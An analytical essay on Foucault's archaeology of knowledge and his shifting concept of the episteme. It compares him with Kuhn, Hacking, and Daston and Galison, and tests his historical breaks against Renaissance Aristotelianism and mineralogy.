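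Foucault insists that these thresholds are not stages through which every field matures. He is right that the gaps between them vary, that two may coincide, and that a field can cross one more than once or never reach it. But his own definitions partly constrain the order. Only a scientific discourse can be formalized, and only a group of statements that already sets standards for others can become scientific. A field could therefore hardly cross the threshold of formalization before first crossing that of scientificity.

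### Mathematics as a bad example

According to Foucault, mathematics is perhaps the only science that crossed all four thresholds at once. It had standards of proof from the start, and the first mathematicians were already building a formal system, even if later mathematicians formalized it again in other ways.

Mathematics has been a good model for scientists who wanted to make their work rigorous, but Foucault calls it "a bad example" for historians. In the familiar story, geometry emerged from land measurement suddenly, once and for all. A historian who takes this as the pattern will look for a single beginning in chemistry or economics too, and will treat whatever came before it as tentative or failed attempts. That historian will then reduce the separate dates for Locke, Ricardo and Jevons to the single question of whether economics was a science yet.

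Foucault's claim that mathematics was formal from the start is doubtful. Egyptian and Babylonian scribes calculated areas by regular procedures more than a thousand years before Euclid, without stating any axioms. Mathematicians also used the calculus for well over a century before they agreed on a rigorous definition of a limit. Foucault could answer that the scribes were not yet doing mathematics, but then his claim becomes true by definition. He does allow for later formalizations, including that of the calculus, but it is odd to call a practice formal from the start when its users worked for so long without secure foundations.

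He had been more careful in his reply to the Cercle d'épistémologie. As Kingston University summarises it, he called mathematics a "limit-case" and held that even mathematicians work in a historical space that their formal systems do not exhaust. He also distinguished two kinds of conditions of possibility. The first is the formal and semantic rules that a statement must satisfy to belong to a science. The second is what had to be in place for the science to exist historically. The rules of proof determine whether an argument belongs to geometry, but they cannot explain why or when people began to write such arguments down. Foucault called it a "formalising illusion" to treat the first kind as though it were also the second.

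This version makes his point without relying on the doubtful history. Mathematicians can reconstruct nearly all of their past within their present theories, which makes it unusually easy for them to forget that the past happened differently. Foucault recommended sciences such as biology, political economy and linguistics as better models.

### Three histories of the same science

In *The Archaeology of Knowledge*, Foucault pairs three kinds of history with the last three thresholds. Positivity has no separate history because the archaeologist studies it together with epistemologization.

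| | Recurrential history | Epistemological history | Archaeological history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Formalization | Scientificity | Epistemologization |
| Norm | The science's present formal system | The fully constituted science | None; being scientific is a fact to describe |
| Question | Where does an earlier result fit in the present theory? | How did a concept or field become scientific, and what stood in the way? | How did a practice produce a body of knowledge that had the role of a science? |
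| Past error | Keeps old work as a special case or a naive model | Judges it as an obstacle that scientists had to overcome | Describes it by the same rules as the accepted truths of its time |
| Example | The history mathematicians tell of their own subject | The work of Bachelard and Canguilhem | Foucault's own work |

Foucault took the account of recurrential history from the philosopher Michel Serres. One of his examples is the Greek method of exhaustion, which mathematicians now regard as a naive form of the integral calculus. Archimedes used it to find the area between a parabola and a straight line. In modern notation, one such region lies under the curve *y* = 1 − *x*² and above the horizontal axis. The largest triangle that fits on the same base has an area of 1. Archimedes filled the gaps with smaller triangles, which add 1/4, then 1/16, then 1/64 and so on, and proved that the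 whole area can be neither more nor less than 4/3. Integrating 1 − *x*² from −1 to 1 gives the same answer. The old result is still correct, and mathematicians have made it part of a more general theory.

The word "recurrential" can be confusing, because Bachelard's histories are recurrent too. Foucault separates the two kinds of history by whether past work remains part of the science. For a mathematician, Archimedes' triangles are still part of mathematics. For Bachelard, Réaumur's sponge is something physicists had to get rid of, and a history that recounts this has to oppose truth to error and the scientific to the unscientific. Foucault accepts this, since a historian who wants to know how a science became free of something needs the finished science as a norm.

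The archaeologist asks how a body of knowledge came to play the role of a science, whether or not it ever became one. For example, medical writing on mental illness was only a small part of what people knew and said about madness in the Classical age, but in the nineteenth century psychiatrists supplied the model for the rest and had the authority to make decisions. A historian can describe this change without settling how much of what the psychiatrists believed was true.

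Fresnel's theory of light, though not one of Foucault's examples, shows how the three kinds of history could address different questions about the same work. His equations survive in Maxwell's theory, so they have a place in a recurrential history. In an epistemological history, his ether would probably appear as a picture that physicists had to give up. An archaeologist would ask what allowed physicists of the time to argue about the ether's density as a scientific matter, but not about its sympathies and antipathies. The comparison between Newton's momentum and Einstein's, on which Weinberg relied, is close to the recurrential kind, since it treats the older formula as a limiting case of the newer one.

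Archaeology therefore adds another history to the existing ones without abolishing them. Foucault rejects the use of a single division between the scientific and the not yet scientific for every field and period. In his introduction, he says that a discovery has a different importance in small-scale and large-scale histories of science, and that neither kind of history can replace the other.

Foucault did think that Bachelard's followers needed his help. Althusser held that a science establishes itself by breaking with its own ideological past. Foucault replied that a new science does not dissolve the savoir around it. Morbid anatomy, for example, did not absorb clinical medicine. Nor does ideology fade as a science becomes more rigorous. Foucault says that political economy served the interests of the bourgeoisie and that its concepts reflect this, but that this does not justify treating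 all its statements as false. Economists could also correct their errors without changing what their science did in society. To understand its social role, a historian has to study how economists formed their objects and concepts, and how their practice worked among other practices.

Foucault says less about how archaeology depends on the other two histories. A historian can date the first two thresholds without deciding what is true, because epistemologization requires only that people claim to have standards and that the claim is influential. The threshold of scientificity is harder to date, because statements must meet "a number of formal criteria" that Foucault does not list, so somebody has to decide what they are. When he says that biology gained a new scientificity with Cuvier, he seems to rely on the kind of judgement that Canguilhem made. This supports Ribeiro's view, against Machado's,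 that Foucault modified the recurrent history of science without giving it up.

### The episteme as a set of relations

Foucault brings back the word *episteme* only near the end of the 1969 book. He redefines it as all the relations that a historian can discover, for a given period, between the sciences and the discursive practices that give rise to them. These include how each practice crosses its thresholds, whether different practices cross theirs at the same time, and how neighbouring sciences affect one another. An episteme is not, as readers might suspect, a world-view, a general stage of reason, or a body of laws "written once and for all by some anonymous hand".

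Around 1700, for example, mathematicians had a formal science, writers on money were just acquiring standards of proof, and people who wrote about madness had neither a science nor a discipline. A reader of *The Order of Things* would look for a principle that these fields shared. Under the new definition, this unevenness is part of the episteme. A historian who found that two fields had little in common would learn something about the period's episteme, whereas under the earlier definition the same finding would have been evidence against its existence.

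This gives up much of the earlier claim. In 1966 the episteme of a culture defined "the conditions of possibility of all knowledge", so a grammarian and a banker depended on the same conditions. Foucault still speaks of the relations that hold in a given period, and in that sense a period still has one episteme. But this is now true by definition, because all the relations in a period count as one set, just as a family has one set of relationships even if its members get on badly.

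The episteme also no longer covers practices such as currency reform, only the sciences and the discursive practices that produce them. Foucault imagines other archaeologies for other kinds of savoir. An archaeologist of painting would ask whether the painters of a period worked with ideas of depth, colour and proportion that people had already named and discussed, and whether this savoir was present in their teaching, their techniques and even the movements of their hands. An archaeologist of sexuality could study how sciences of it arose, but also what people were allowed or forbidden to say about it, a direction Foucault calls "ethical".

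Finally, Foucault now treats the episteme as a set of relations between sciences that constantly form and shift, and that nobody can finish describing. He denies that it is a motionless figure that appears one day and wipes out everything before it. This change makes the episteme easier to defend but leaves the boundaries between periods unclear. If the relations are always changing, a historian needs a further reason to say that one episteme ended in 1800 and another began. Foucault still uses "Classical period" as a date without explaining how it follows from the new definition.

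In the introduction, Foucault says he wants to avoid *total history*, which looks for the one principle that gives a civilisation its "face" and ties its economy, customs and ideas together. He contrasts it with *general history*, in which the historian sets out several series of events, each with its own dates, and examines how they are actually related. Foucault is too easy on himself when he blames a lack of signposting for making the 1966 book look like total history, because its sentence about a single episteme is clear.

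Foucault's approach still differs from Kant's. Philosophers who follow Kant start from the fact that sciences exist and ask what makes them legitimate. Foucault starts from the same fact, but he asks what it is for a science to exist as a science at a particular time, and he looks for the answer in historical practices instead of in the mind of a knower.

### From paradigm to apparatus

Foucault criticised the 1966 book again in *Truth and Power*, a 1976 interview with Alessandro Fontana and Pasquale Pasquino. He said he had tried to describe different "régimes" of discourse but had confused them too much with "systematicity, theoretical form, or something like a paradigm". *Paradigm* is Thomas Kuhn's word for the framework that a community of scientists shares. Foucault now thought he had missed the role of power. By power he meant the way some statements govern others and so determine which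 propositions scientists will accept for testing, not a government imposing its views on scientists.

His example is medicine, where the change took twenty-five or thirty years around the end of the eighteenth century. Doctors dropped many propositions they had thought true. They also changed how they spoke, what they looked at, and the practices that supported their knowledge. A historian who compared only the theories would miss most of this.

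The idea is less of a departure than Foucault makes it sound. In 1969 he had already defined epistemologization partly by dominance, since some statements become a model or a test for the rest. His account of nineteenth-century psychiatrists, who had the authority to decide who was mad, is already close to an account of power. *The Order of Things* contains much less about dominance and authority. Foucault explains there how Linnaeus described a stamen, but says little about who had the authority to reject a description.

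In the same interview he gave another reason for avoiding the exact sciences. He thought that asking how theoretical physics or organic chemistry depends on political and economic structures set an impossibly high standard for explanation. Psychiatry was easier because its scientific standing was low and its connections with institutions were obvious. This was a sensible way to choose a first case, but he never went on to date the thresholds of physics, so the scheme remains untested on the science that Weinberg and Bachelard cared about most.

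In a 1977 conversation printed in *Power/Knowledge*, Foucault said that his attempt to write a history of the episteme had left him in an "impasse". By then he was working with a broader idea, the *apparatus* (*dispositif*). An apparatus is a system of relations between things as different as laws, buildings, administrative measures, scientific statements and moral principles, and it takes shape in response to an urgent need. Imprisonment, for example, came to seem the most efficient and rational way of dealing with crime. But prisons also brought offenders together and turned them into a separate criminal population, which nobody had planned. From about the 1830s, other people found uses for this population, such as organising prostitution for profit.

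In 1977, Foucault redefined the episteme as an apparatus made up only of discourse. It selects, from all possible statements, those that are acceptable within a field of science and that someone can therefore call true or false. He adds that it does not separate the true from the false. If a botanist in 1750 reported that aconite has six petal-like parts, others could count them and correct him. If he reported instead that snakes lie still at the sound of a Greek word, as Paracelsus believed, they would be more likely to leave the remark out of natural history than to refute it. The episteme, defined this way, accounts for the difference between these two reactions.

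This is the clearest of Foucault's three definitions, but it does not fit the 1966 book especially well. An apparatus meets an urgent need, and he never says what need the Classical table of plants, words and coins was supposed to meet. Restricting the episteme to discourse is also questionable. Jacques-Alain Miller, one of his questioners, objected that institutions are themselves partly made of discourse. Foucault agreed and said the distinction did not matter much to him. He asked how anyone could say which part of the Military School in Paris was discourse and which was institution, given the architect's plan and the finished building. That is a fair answer about apparatuses, but it leaves little to distinguish an episteme from any other apparatus except its role in determining what counts as scientific.

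## Kuhn, Hacking, and Daston and Galison: other histories of what makes science possible

In 1976 Foucault complained that he had made régimes of discourse look like paradigms, a term from the American historian Thomas Kuhn (1922–1996). Sciortino (2021), in *The Emergence of Objectivity*, reports that the psychologist Jean Piaget had already compared epistemes with paradigms in 1968. Kuhn, the Canadian philosopher Ian Hacking, and the historians Lorraine Daston and Peter Galison all asked, as Foucault did, what has to be in place before scientists can make a certain kind of claim. But unlike him, they did not think that a whole period's knowledge rests on one foundation, and they did not avoid physics.

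### Kuhn's paradigms

Kuhn trained as a physicist, and *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) is mostly about physics, astronomy and chemistry. He used *paradigm* in two senses. The broad sense is a shared framework, which includes values and beliefs about what exists. The narrower sense, which he came to think was deeper, is a solved problem that other scientists imitate as a shared model of good work.

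Kuhn gave an example in a postscript of 1969. Galileo found that a ball rolling down one slope gains just enough speed to climb to the same height on another, however steep. He saw a pendulum's swing in the same way. Christiaan Huygens then treated a solid pendulum as many tiny ones joined together. In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli applied the idea to water running out of a hole in a tank. The jet must leave fast enough to climb back to the level of the surface, so its speed is √(2*gh*), where *h* is the depth of the hole and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. A tank does not look much like a pendulum, and Bernoulli had no rule for treating it as one. Physics students learn to see such likenesses by working through problems, often without being able to say what they have learned.

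Kuhn calls this kind of research *normal science* and compares it to solving puzzles. When scientists can't solve a puzzle, they usually blame their own work before the paradigm. For about sixty years, astronomers using Newton's theory could account for only half of the observed motion of the Moon's perigee, the point in its orbit nearest the Earth. A few people proposed changing the law of gravity, but in 1750 Alexis Clairaut showed that the mistake was in the mathematics.

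An *anomaly* is a result that goes against what the paradigm led scientists to expect. Most anomalies do little harm. But if scientists can't resolve an important one, the field may enter a crisis, in which they try out ideas they would once have dismissed. A *scientific revolution* occurs when they replace the old paradigm with a new one.

Kuhn ends the book by comparing the history of science with Darwin's theory of evolution. He thought Darwin's readers had been more disturbed by the idea that evolution had no goal than by the idea that species change. Living things became more complex and specialised without heading towards anything, and Kuhn suggested that science had developed in the same way, with scientists progressing from what they knew before but not towards a final truth.

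Kuhn accepted that the progress was real. He thought an outsider comparing two theories from the same field could usually tell which came later by how accurately each predicts and how many problems it solves. Newton improved on Aristotle by this test, and Einstein on Newton. But Kuhn saw no steady direction in what physicists had taken the world to contain. He even thought that general relativity was in some ways closer to Aristotle's physics than to Newton's. Perhaps the best illustration is a falling stone, which follows its natural path for both Aristotle and Einstein, whereas Newton needed a force to pull it down. Kuhn also pointed out that scientists can lose explanations. Chemists who believed in phlogiston explained why metals are so much alike by saying that all of them contained it, and Lavoisier's followers had no explanation to replace this one.

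Weinberg objected in *The Revolution That Didn't Happen* (1998) that if theories are only better at solving the problems people happen to have, scientists could save themselves trouble by forgetting the problems. This is a little unfair, because physicists don't choose their puzzles freely. But Kuhn does face a real difficulty, since accuracy is one of his own marks of progress and a more accurate prediction is closer to what happens. Those who define progress as closeness to the truth could reply that Kuhn has conceded their case for measurable quantities and denied it only for the things behind them, a line much like the one Poincaré drew.

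### Paradigm and episteme

A paradigm belongs to a community of specialists, sometimes fewer than a hundred people, whereas an episteme connects botanists with grammarians and bankers. A scientific revolution may therefore matter to hardly anyone outside one specialty. The discovery of X-rays in 1895 upset some physicists, and Lord Kelvin at first suspected a hoax, but astronomers could add X-rays to what they already knew.

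As Peters points out, Foucault's historical a priori is a closer equivalent to Kuhn's paradigm, because it also belongs to a single field. But scientists who share a paradigm agree about which solutions are good, whereas a historical a priori only gives them common ground on which to disagree. Linnaeus and Adanson, for example, had common ground but did not agree on a model of how to classify a plant. Kuhn thought that students of light before Newton belonged to competing schools without a paradigm, and he left open whether any part of social science had acquired one. A historian with only Kuhn's concepts might therefore see little more than rival schools in eighteenth-century writing on wealth, where Foucault found a good deal of order.

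Scientists are also more aware of a paradigm than of an episteme. They can name the work they admire and give a student the textbook. For this reason Peters calls paradigms sociological facts, and contrasts them with Foucault's conditions of knowledge, which nobody could have discovered by interviewing Linnaeus. But Kuhn's scientists cannot fully state what they have learned from their examples either, so the contrast is less sharp than it looks.

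Foucault's account contains nothing like Kuhn's anomalies. Kuhn might have looked for the start of a crisis in the plants that Linnaeus's system grouped badly, but Foucault never suggests that they put the Classical episteme under strain. Nor did he try in 1966 to explain why epistemes change. Kuhn could explain why chemists in the 1780s were ready for a new theory. They had found that metals gain weight when they burn, which was hard to explain if the metals were losing phlogiston. But this sort of explanation works for one field at a time, so if botany, grammar and economics did change together, their separate anomalies would not explain the timing.

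Sciortino argues that Kuhn, Foucault and Hacking all aimed to explain how objectivity is possible, by which he means how a community comes to discuss a claim as true or false, and then to agree about it. All three turned Kant's fixed conditions of knowledge into historical ones, and Kuhn described himself as "a Kantian with moveable categories". Sciortino places epistemes and Hacking's styles of reasoning at a deeper level than paradigms. This seems right, at least for styles. Chemists on both sides of the phlogiston dispute did experiments and weighed the results, and Hacking wanted to understand the kind of reasoning they shared.

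### Hacking's styles of reasoning

According to Martínez (2022), in *Number and Things*, Hacking (1936–2023) often acknowledged Foucault's influence, which came mainly through *The Order of Things*. The influence shows in *The Emergence of Probability* (1975), where he asked why nobody had a mathematical theory of probability before about 1660, although people had gambled for thousands of years. Earlier scholars had called an opinion probable if respected authorities approved of it. Hacking credited physicians and alchemists, who read the signs of nature, with the idea that one thing can be stronger or weaker evidence for another. Daston (2007), in *The History of Emergences*, recalls that the book's title struck her when she came across it in 1975, because the fashionable word then was "revolution".

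Hacking later studied what he calls *styles of reasoning*, which last much longer than an episteme. *"Style" for Historians and Philosophers* (Hacking, 1992) starts from the historian Alistair Crombie's list of six styles of scientific thinking: mathematical postulation, experiment, the construction of models, classification, statistics, and historical derivation. Hacking adapts the list slightly, for example by adding a laboratory style that began around the time of Robert Boyle's air pump, in which scientists build apparatus to produce phenomena and test their models against them.

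Hacking's main claim is that a style makes certain sentences candidates for truth or falsehood. Sciortino illustrates this with Euclid's theorem that any prism with a triangular base divides into three equal pyramids. On this view, the sentence would have been neither true nor false for a Babylonian, because Babylonian mathematicians did not use deductive proof, while Greek mathematicians could argue about it even before anyone had proved it. The claim about the Babylonians is slightly too strong. A Babylonian could have cut up a clay prism and weighed the pieces, and Egyptian scribes already had a correct procedure for the volume of a truncated pyramid. But they had no way to establish such a claim exactly for every prism. Hacking leaves room for this objection, since he thinks the Babylonians may have had a style of their own.

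Hacking gave a stranger example in *Language, Truth, and Reason* (1982). The Renaissance physician Paracelsus recommended mercury for syphilis because the metal bears the sign of the planet Mercury, the planet is a sign of the marketplace, and people catch syphilis in the marketplace. A modern doctor could test whether mercury helps by comparing patients who take it with patients who do not, but no experiment would show whether the metal signifies the marketplace. Modern readers cannot see what would make that claim true or false. In 1992 Hacking described Paracelsus's reasoning as a style that has died out. It is very close to Foucault's Renaissance episteme, and Hacking could explain no better than Foucault why people gave it up.

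A style makes a sentence a candidate for truth or falsehood, but does not make it true. "Unemployment rose last year" can be true or false because statisticians have a way of counting the unemployed, but they have to count them to find out which. Hacking therefore rejects the view that scientists construct facts by negotiating with each other. A review of *Historical Ontology*, the book in which he reprinted the essay, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes his view of reason as relativist but "neither subjective nor constructivist". He accepts a kind of circularity, though, and calls styles "self-authenticating". People can only find out whether such a sentence is true by using the style that made it a candidate, so they have no higher standard by which to judge the style. Hacking thinks this helps explain why scientists often refute theories but never a style.

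Each style also introduces a new kind of object, and people then argue about whether the objects exist:

| Style | Objects | Dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Numbers and shapes | Do abstract objects exist? |
| Laboratory science | Electrons and other things nobody can see | Are they real, or only useful in theories? |
| Classification | Genera and families | Are they in nature, or did people make them up, as Buffon thought? |
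| Statistics | Rates of unemployment | Do they describe a population, or only how institutions classify and measure it? |
| Historical derivation | Languages with a common history | Are they real, or a way of organising a mess? |

Foucault tied the dispute about genera to eighteenth-century natural history, but Hacking sees it as a by-product of classification in any period. That would explain why biologists still argue about whether species are real.

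Hacking thinks that all six of Crombie's styles are still in use. He considers Bopp's work on languages a perfect starting point for the style of historical derivation, though he has doubts about Cuvier. On this account, scientists around 1800 gained a new way of reasoning and kept the old one, so the change looks less like the end of an episteme.

In *Michel Foucault's Immature Science* (1979), Hacking called the fields that Foucault studied "immature", in contrast to sciences such as physics. Bytniewski, writing in Polish, asks whether this means the human sciences are immature by nature, or only in the way that natural sciences once were. Hacking's later work suggests a partial answer. He holds that the styles of classification and historical derivation have never produced results as stable as those of mathematics or the laboratory. Natural history and Bopp's philology relied on these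 two styles. If Hacking is right, breaks like those Foucault described may be common in such fields without being common in science as a whole.

It is hard to say what counts as a style, however. Other philosophers have proposed witchcraft, psychiatry and the psychoanalytic case history. Hacking would accept only ways of reasoning that introduce new kinds of objects and sentences and have their own techniques for keeping results stable, but by 1992 he had worked out those techniques for only a few styles. He also depends heavily on Crombie, and admitted that his proposal would be suspect if Crombie's history proved incoherent. Simos and Arabatzis, in *Ian Hacking's metahistory of science*, conclude that he used history to address philosophical problems rather than using philosophy to tell stories about the past. This seems fair, and it means that a historian studying what happened to natural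 history around 1800 will still need Foucault or someone like him.

### Objectivity in scientific atlases

Hacking organised a week-long conference on historical epistemology in Toronto in 1993, and the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science also classes Daston's work as historical epistemology. She and Galison asked when scientists began to want to be objective, and looked for the answer in atlases, collections of pictures that teach scientists what to look for in a liver, a cloud or a constellation.

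Daston and Galison (1992), in *The Image of Objectivity*, explain why atlases are good evidence. No two livers are exactly alike, so an anatomist who wants to show a normal one has to choose it or make it up. How atlas makers did this, and how they justified it, reveals what they thought a faithful picture was. Daston and Galison distinguish three ideals:

- **Truth-to-nature** guided atlas makers in the eighteenth century. The anatomist Bernhard Siegfried Albinus wanted to show the human skeleton in its perfection, so he looked for one that was neither too tall nor too short and corrected its faults.
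- **Mechanical objectivity** appeared in the middle of the nineteenth century. Scientists now tried to keep their own judgement out of the picture. In the 1850s the physiologist Otto Funke drew crystals with yellowed edges and distorted corners, although he knew that his microscope and samples had caused them.
- **Trained judgment** became important in the twentieth century. Frederic and Erna Gibbs published an atlas of brain-wave recordings in 1941 to train readers to recognise patterns by eye, and argued that accuracy should not be sacrificed to objectivity.

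Funke drew by hand, so the ideal of mechanical objectivity cannot simply have been a result of photography. The dates are also looser than Foucault's. In a chapter of *Objectivity in Science* (2015), edited by Padovani, Richardson and Tsou, Galison stresses that mechanical objectivity supplemented truth-to-nature without eliminating it. In the foreword to *Objektivität* (2007), the German edition of *Objectivity*, Daston and Galison write that this history cuts across the usual periods and disciplines and consists less of breaks than of new arrangements. Like Foucault, they found something common to very different sciences, but they did not conclude that it was the only thing possible at the time.

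They open the book with the British physicist Arthur Worthington, who began studying splashes in 1875. He describes his method in *The Splash of a Drop* (1895). In a darkened room, he released a drop and an ivory ball at the same moment. The ball struck a plate and set off a spark, which lit the splash for an instant, and he drew the image that remained in his eye. By lowering the plate a quarter of an inch, he could delay the spark by about 0.0026 seconds and see a slightly later stage. He put together thirty drawings of a drop of mercury hitting glass, showing stages within a twentieth of a second, as the liquid shoots out in regular rays.

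In 1894 he photographed splashes, and they were much less regular. He then admitted that he had made many drawings of lopsided splashes and left them out, "if only because identical irregularities never recur". He wrote that an observer's mind becomes filled with an ideal "Auto-Splash" that may never occur. Daston and Galison see this as a shock that turned what had been good scientific practice into a psychological failing, and as typical of a wider change in the sciences of observation.

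Worthington's lecture is calmer than Daston and Galison's account of it. He welcomed the photographs as confirmation of the drawings, matched several of them to particular drawings, and said they had revealed few new points. Daston and Galison also emphasize his phrase "objective view", but he borrowed it from a colleague to distinguish a detailed photograph of an object from a photograph of its shadow, so it had little to do with bias. Still, he had published symmetrical splashes for almost twenty years without defending his selection, and he now felt he had to explain it. The lecture is better evidence of this change in what scientists had to justify than of a sudden conversion.

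### Progress toward objectivity

Foucault set his work against histories in which knowledge progresses towards objectivity. First Things' *Objectivity* quotes a passage in which Daston and Galison write that objectivity is not the same as truth or certainty and "is younger than both". Albinus would probably have thought it careless to draw a skeleton with a cracked rib just because the rib in front of him was cracked. He was not trying and failing to be objective. If they are right, objectivity in this sense cannot be a goal that scientists were approaching all along, since for much of that time they did not have that goal.

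Weinberg's version of progressive history survives this fairly well, because he wrote of progress toward truth. Albinus and Funke both wanted to show what was really there, though they disagreed about how. Daston and Galison also say that they have dated only one part of the modern idea of objectivity, which also includes emotional detachment and correct procedure. They have not dated objectivity in Sciortino's sense either, since Greek geometers could agree about a proof long before anyone wanted pictures that showed no trace of their maker.

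A defender of progress can also reply that a standard may have a beginning and still be better than what came before. Nobody in 1700 demanded double-blind clinical trials, but such trials expose mistakes that earlier doctors had no good way of detecting. Worthington had a similar reason to trust the camera. He had recorded some splashes as "quite regular" when photographs taken at the same moment showed that they were not. When he flashed a photograph of an irregular splash on a screen, most people took it for a symmetrical star. He had found a real error in how people see that would have been an error in 1700 too.

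Daston and Galison can accept this, since they ask only where the ideal of objectivity came from, not whether science is objective. Hacking (2015), in *Let's not talk about objectivity*, goes further and denies that there is any problem about objectivity itself. He argues that people call something objective to rule out particular failings. If so, scientists can improve their standards by discovering a new failing and learning to avoid it, without a general idea of objectivity to aim at.

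Mechanical objectivity was not clearly better for every purpose. Funke's method required him to print what he knew were distortions, and the Gibbses had good reason to trust a trained eye over a purely mechanical reading. A botanist identifying a flower may still do better with a drawing of a typical specimen than with a photograph of a damaged one.

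## Did European knowledge break where Foucault says it did?

In Daston and Galison's account, an old ideal of scientific picture-making survived for decades beside a new one. Foucault claimed two much sharper breaks, around 1650 and around 1800. The evidence is better for the second break than for the first, and better for the study of living things than for the study of wealth.

### Magicians and Aristotelians

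When Michel Foucault finished his manuscript in 1965, French historians of science had a low opinion of the sixteenth century. In *Faire l'histoire des sciences de la Renaissance au milieu des années 1960* (2012), the Toulouse historian Didier Foucault quotes René Taton, the editor of a standard history of science, who saw the period mainly as a stage on the way to the Scientific Revolution. Two of Taton's contributors, Émile Guyénot and Jean Théodoridès, remarked that the naturalist Ulisse Aldrovandi gave 294 pages to the horse, of which only three or four describe it as a zoologist would. The rest cover horses in war, proverbs, medals, sacrifices and myths, including centaurs.

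Michel Foucault could explain the other 290 pages. It makes more sense to suppose that Aldrovandi took stories and emblems, like the horse's teeth, to be signs of its nature than that he was trying to do zoology and wasted nearly 99 per cent of his space. Didier Foucault calls this approach a complete reversal of perspective, and credits it with making astrology, alchemy and natural magic respectable subjects for historians of science.

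But the choice of authors is lopsided. Didier Foucault points out that the chapter relies on Paracelsus, Giambattista della Porta's book on natural magic, Tommaso Campanella and Oswald Crollius's treatise on signatures, and passes over Leonardo, Copernicus and the surgeon Ambroise Paré. It uses Girolamo Cardano only as the author of *On Subtlety*, a book about the hidden properties of things, and not as a mathematician. In 1545 Cardano published a rule for solving equations such as *x*³ + 6*x* = 20. The rule gives *x* = ∛(√108 + 10) − ∛(√108 − 10), which equals 2. Cardano proved the rule by dividing up a cube, without using sympathies or signatures. So even an author Michel Foucault relied on had another way of establishing things. Michel Foucault could reply that he was not studying mathematics, but in 1966 he had claimed that a single episteme made all the knowledge of a period possible.

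Aristotle is a bigger omission. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotelianism in the Renaissance*, he remained the indispensable reference point for philosophy up to the seventeenth century, and his work also supported teaching in medicine, law and theology. Ian Maclean's reply to Foucault, *Foucault's Renaissance Episteme Reassessed: An Aristotelian Counterblast* (1998), centres on this tradition. The objection is serious because Aristotelians defined a thing by its genus and its difference. They defined a human being, for example, as an animal (genus) that can reason (difference). This is already knowledge by identity and difference, which Foucault assigned to the Classical age.

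Andrea Cesalpino, an Aristotelian who taught at Pisa, grouped plants by their fruits and seeds in 1583, and Linnaeus later honoured him as the first true systematist. Foucault cites Cesalpino in *The Order of Things*, but for an analogy between a plant and an upright animal. Cesalpino's work contains both the analogy and the classification, so whether a historian finds a Renaissance episteme or a forerunner of Linnaeus in it can depend on which of the two they quote.

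Aristotelians and magicians also argued with each other. In 1557 the physician Julius Caesar Scaliger published an enormous attack on Cardano's *On Subtlety*. Writing about the two men, Maclean (2016) mentions Foucault's episteme alongside a similar idea from the English philosopher R. G. Collingwood, who wrote of "absolute presuppositions", commitments that later historians can identify but that the thinkers of an age cannot see. Foucault might say that Scaliger and Cardano shared such commitments, since they disagreed about how to interpret the same natural signs. That is quite possible, but the shared commitments would have to be broader than resemblance to include Scaliger.

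Some Renaissance writers recognised resemblance as a way of thinking and objected to it. Ferrari, in *L'épistémè ordinaire de la Renaissance par-delà la ressemblance*, reads Montaigne's *Essays*, from the second half of the sixteenth century, as a vigorous critique of resemblance in the name of diversity and difference. Montaigne died in 1592, more than thirty years before Descartes made the complaint with which Foucault introduces the Classical age. Gouws (1990), in *Foucault and Shakespeare's pedants, dotards and drunks*, adds three scenes in which Shakespeare rejects analogy as a way of presenting knowledge, and names classical authority, logic and rhetoric as the alternatives. Playgoers had to recognise analogy to find its mockery funny, so it must have been common. But if they could laugh at it, it can hardly have been an unconscious condition of all thought.

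The period after 1600 doesn't fit Foucault's scheme neatly either. Sgarbi's *What Does a Renaissance Aristotelian Look Like?* connects the anti-authoritarian attitude of early modern scientists with that of certain Renaissance Aristotelians, although historians often describe modern science as a revolt against Aristotle's authority. Foucault was right that the search for resemblances was an orderly form of knowledge with its own standards, but it was one form among several, and the Aristotelians had some of the tools he assigns to the Classical age long before 1650.

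### Stones and metals

Albury and Oldroyd (1977), in *From Renaissance Mineral Studies to Historical Geology*, applied Foucault's scheme to a subject he had left out. This is a fairer test than re-examining the texts he used, because he could not have picked the evidence to suit his argument.

Some books fit the first break remarkably well, even in their titles, which move from likeness to difference. In 1565 Conrad Gesner published a work on the "figures and likenesses" of fossils, stones and gems. In 1661 John Jonston, whose natural history of quadrupeds is one of Foucault's main examples, published a catalogue of minerals "with their principal differences". Georgius Agricola is harder to place. In 1546 he divided earths into those that farmers cultivate and those that potters, fullers, painters and carpenters use, and he also discussed names that came from a locality or a colour. He repeated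 a claim that burnt and powdered yellow quartz cures mongoose bites, but he attributed it to an author called Horus. Much of his sorting is practical and requires neither hidden sympathies nor a table of all nature.

Foucault's second break, around 1800, combines two changes that did not happen together in mineralogy. People began to look behind the visible surface for something hidden, and they gave the things they studied a history of their own. Albury and Oldroyd think mineralogists began classifying by internal constituents before the last quarter of the eighteenth century, the usual date, and much earlier than naturalists did so for plants and animals. The Swedish chemist Axel Cronstedt had published a mineral system based largely on chemistry in 1758. Torbern Bergman, also Swedish, later recommended analysing minerals mainly in solution, which destroys the visible form that a follower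 of Linnaeus would have described.

Historical study of the Earth came later, roughly when Foucault's dates would place it. In the 1780s the German mineralogist Abraham Gottlob Werner founded a science of rock formations called geognosy, which he kept separate from both the description of minerals and speculation about the Earth's origin. Earlier writers had hinted at a historical approach. Bergman wrote in 1766 that fossils are like medals and that the layers containing them are "archives older than all annals". Buffon hoped in 1778 to uncover the Earth's past from its "monuments", though Albury and Oldroyd think that in practice he reasoned more as if he were inventing a theory of its origin. They find no general programme before Werner's for working out the Earth's history from its strata. Werner's follower Leopold von Buch compared rock formations to the numbered houses of a street, and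 thought it natural to classify a rock by its place in the sequence.

In the study of minerals, the turn inwards came about a generation before the turn to history. That doesn't refute Foucault's account of botany or grammar, but it suggests that the event of 1800 was at least two changes, which happened closer together in the fields he chose than in mineralogy.

### Cuvier before the historians of biology

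In May 1969, at a Paris institute's colloquium for the 200th anniversary of Georges Cuvier's birth, Foucault had to defend his account of Cuvier in front of specialists. The English translation, *Cuvier's Situation in the History of Biology* (Foucault, 2017), includes both his talk and the discussion.

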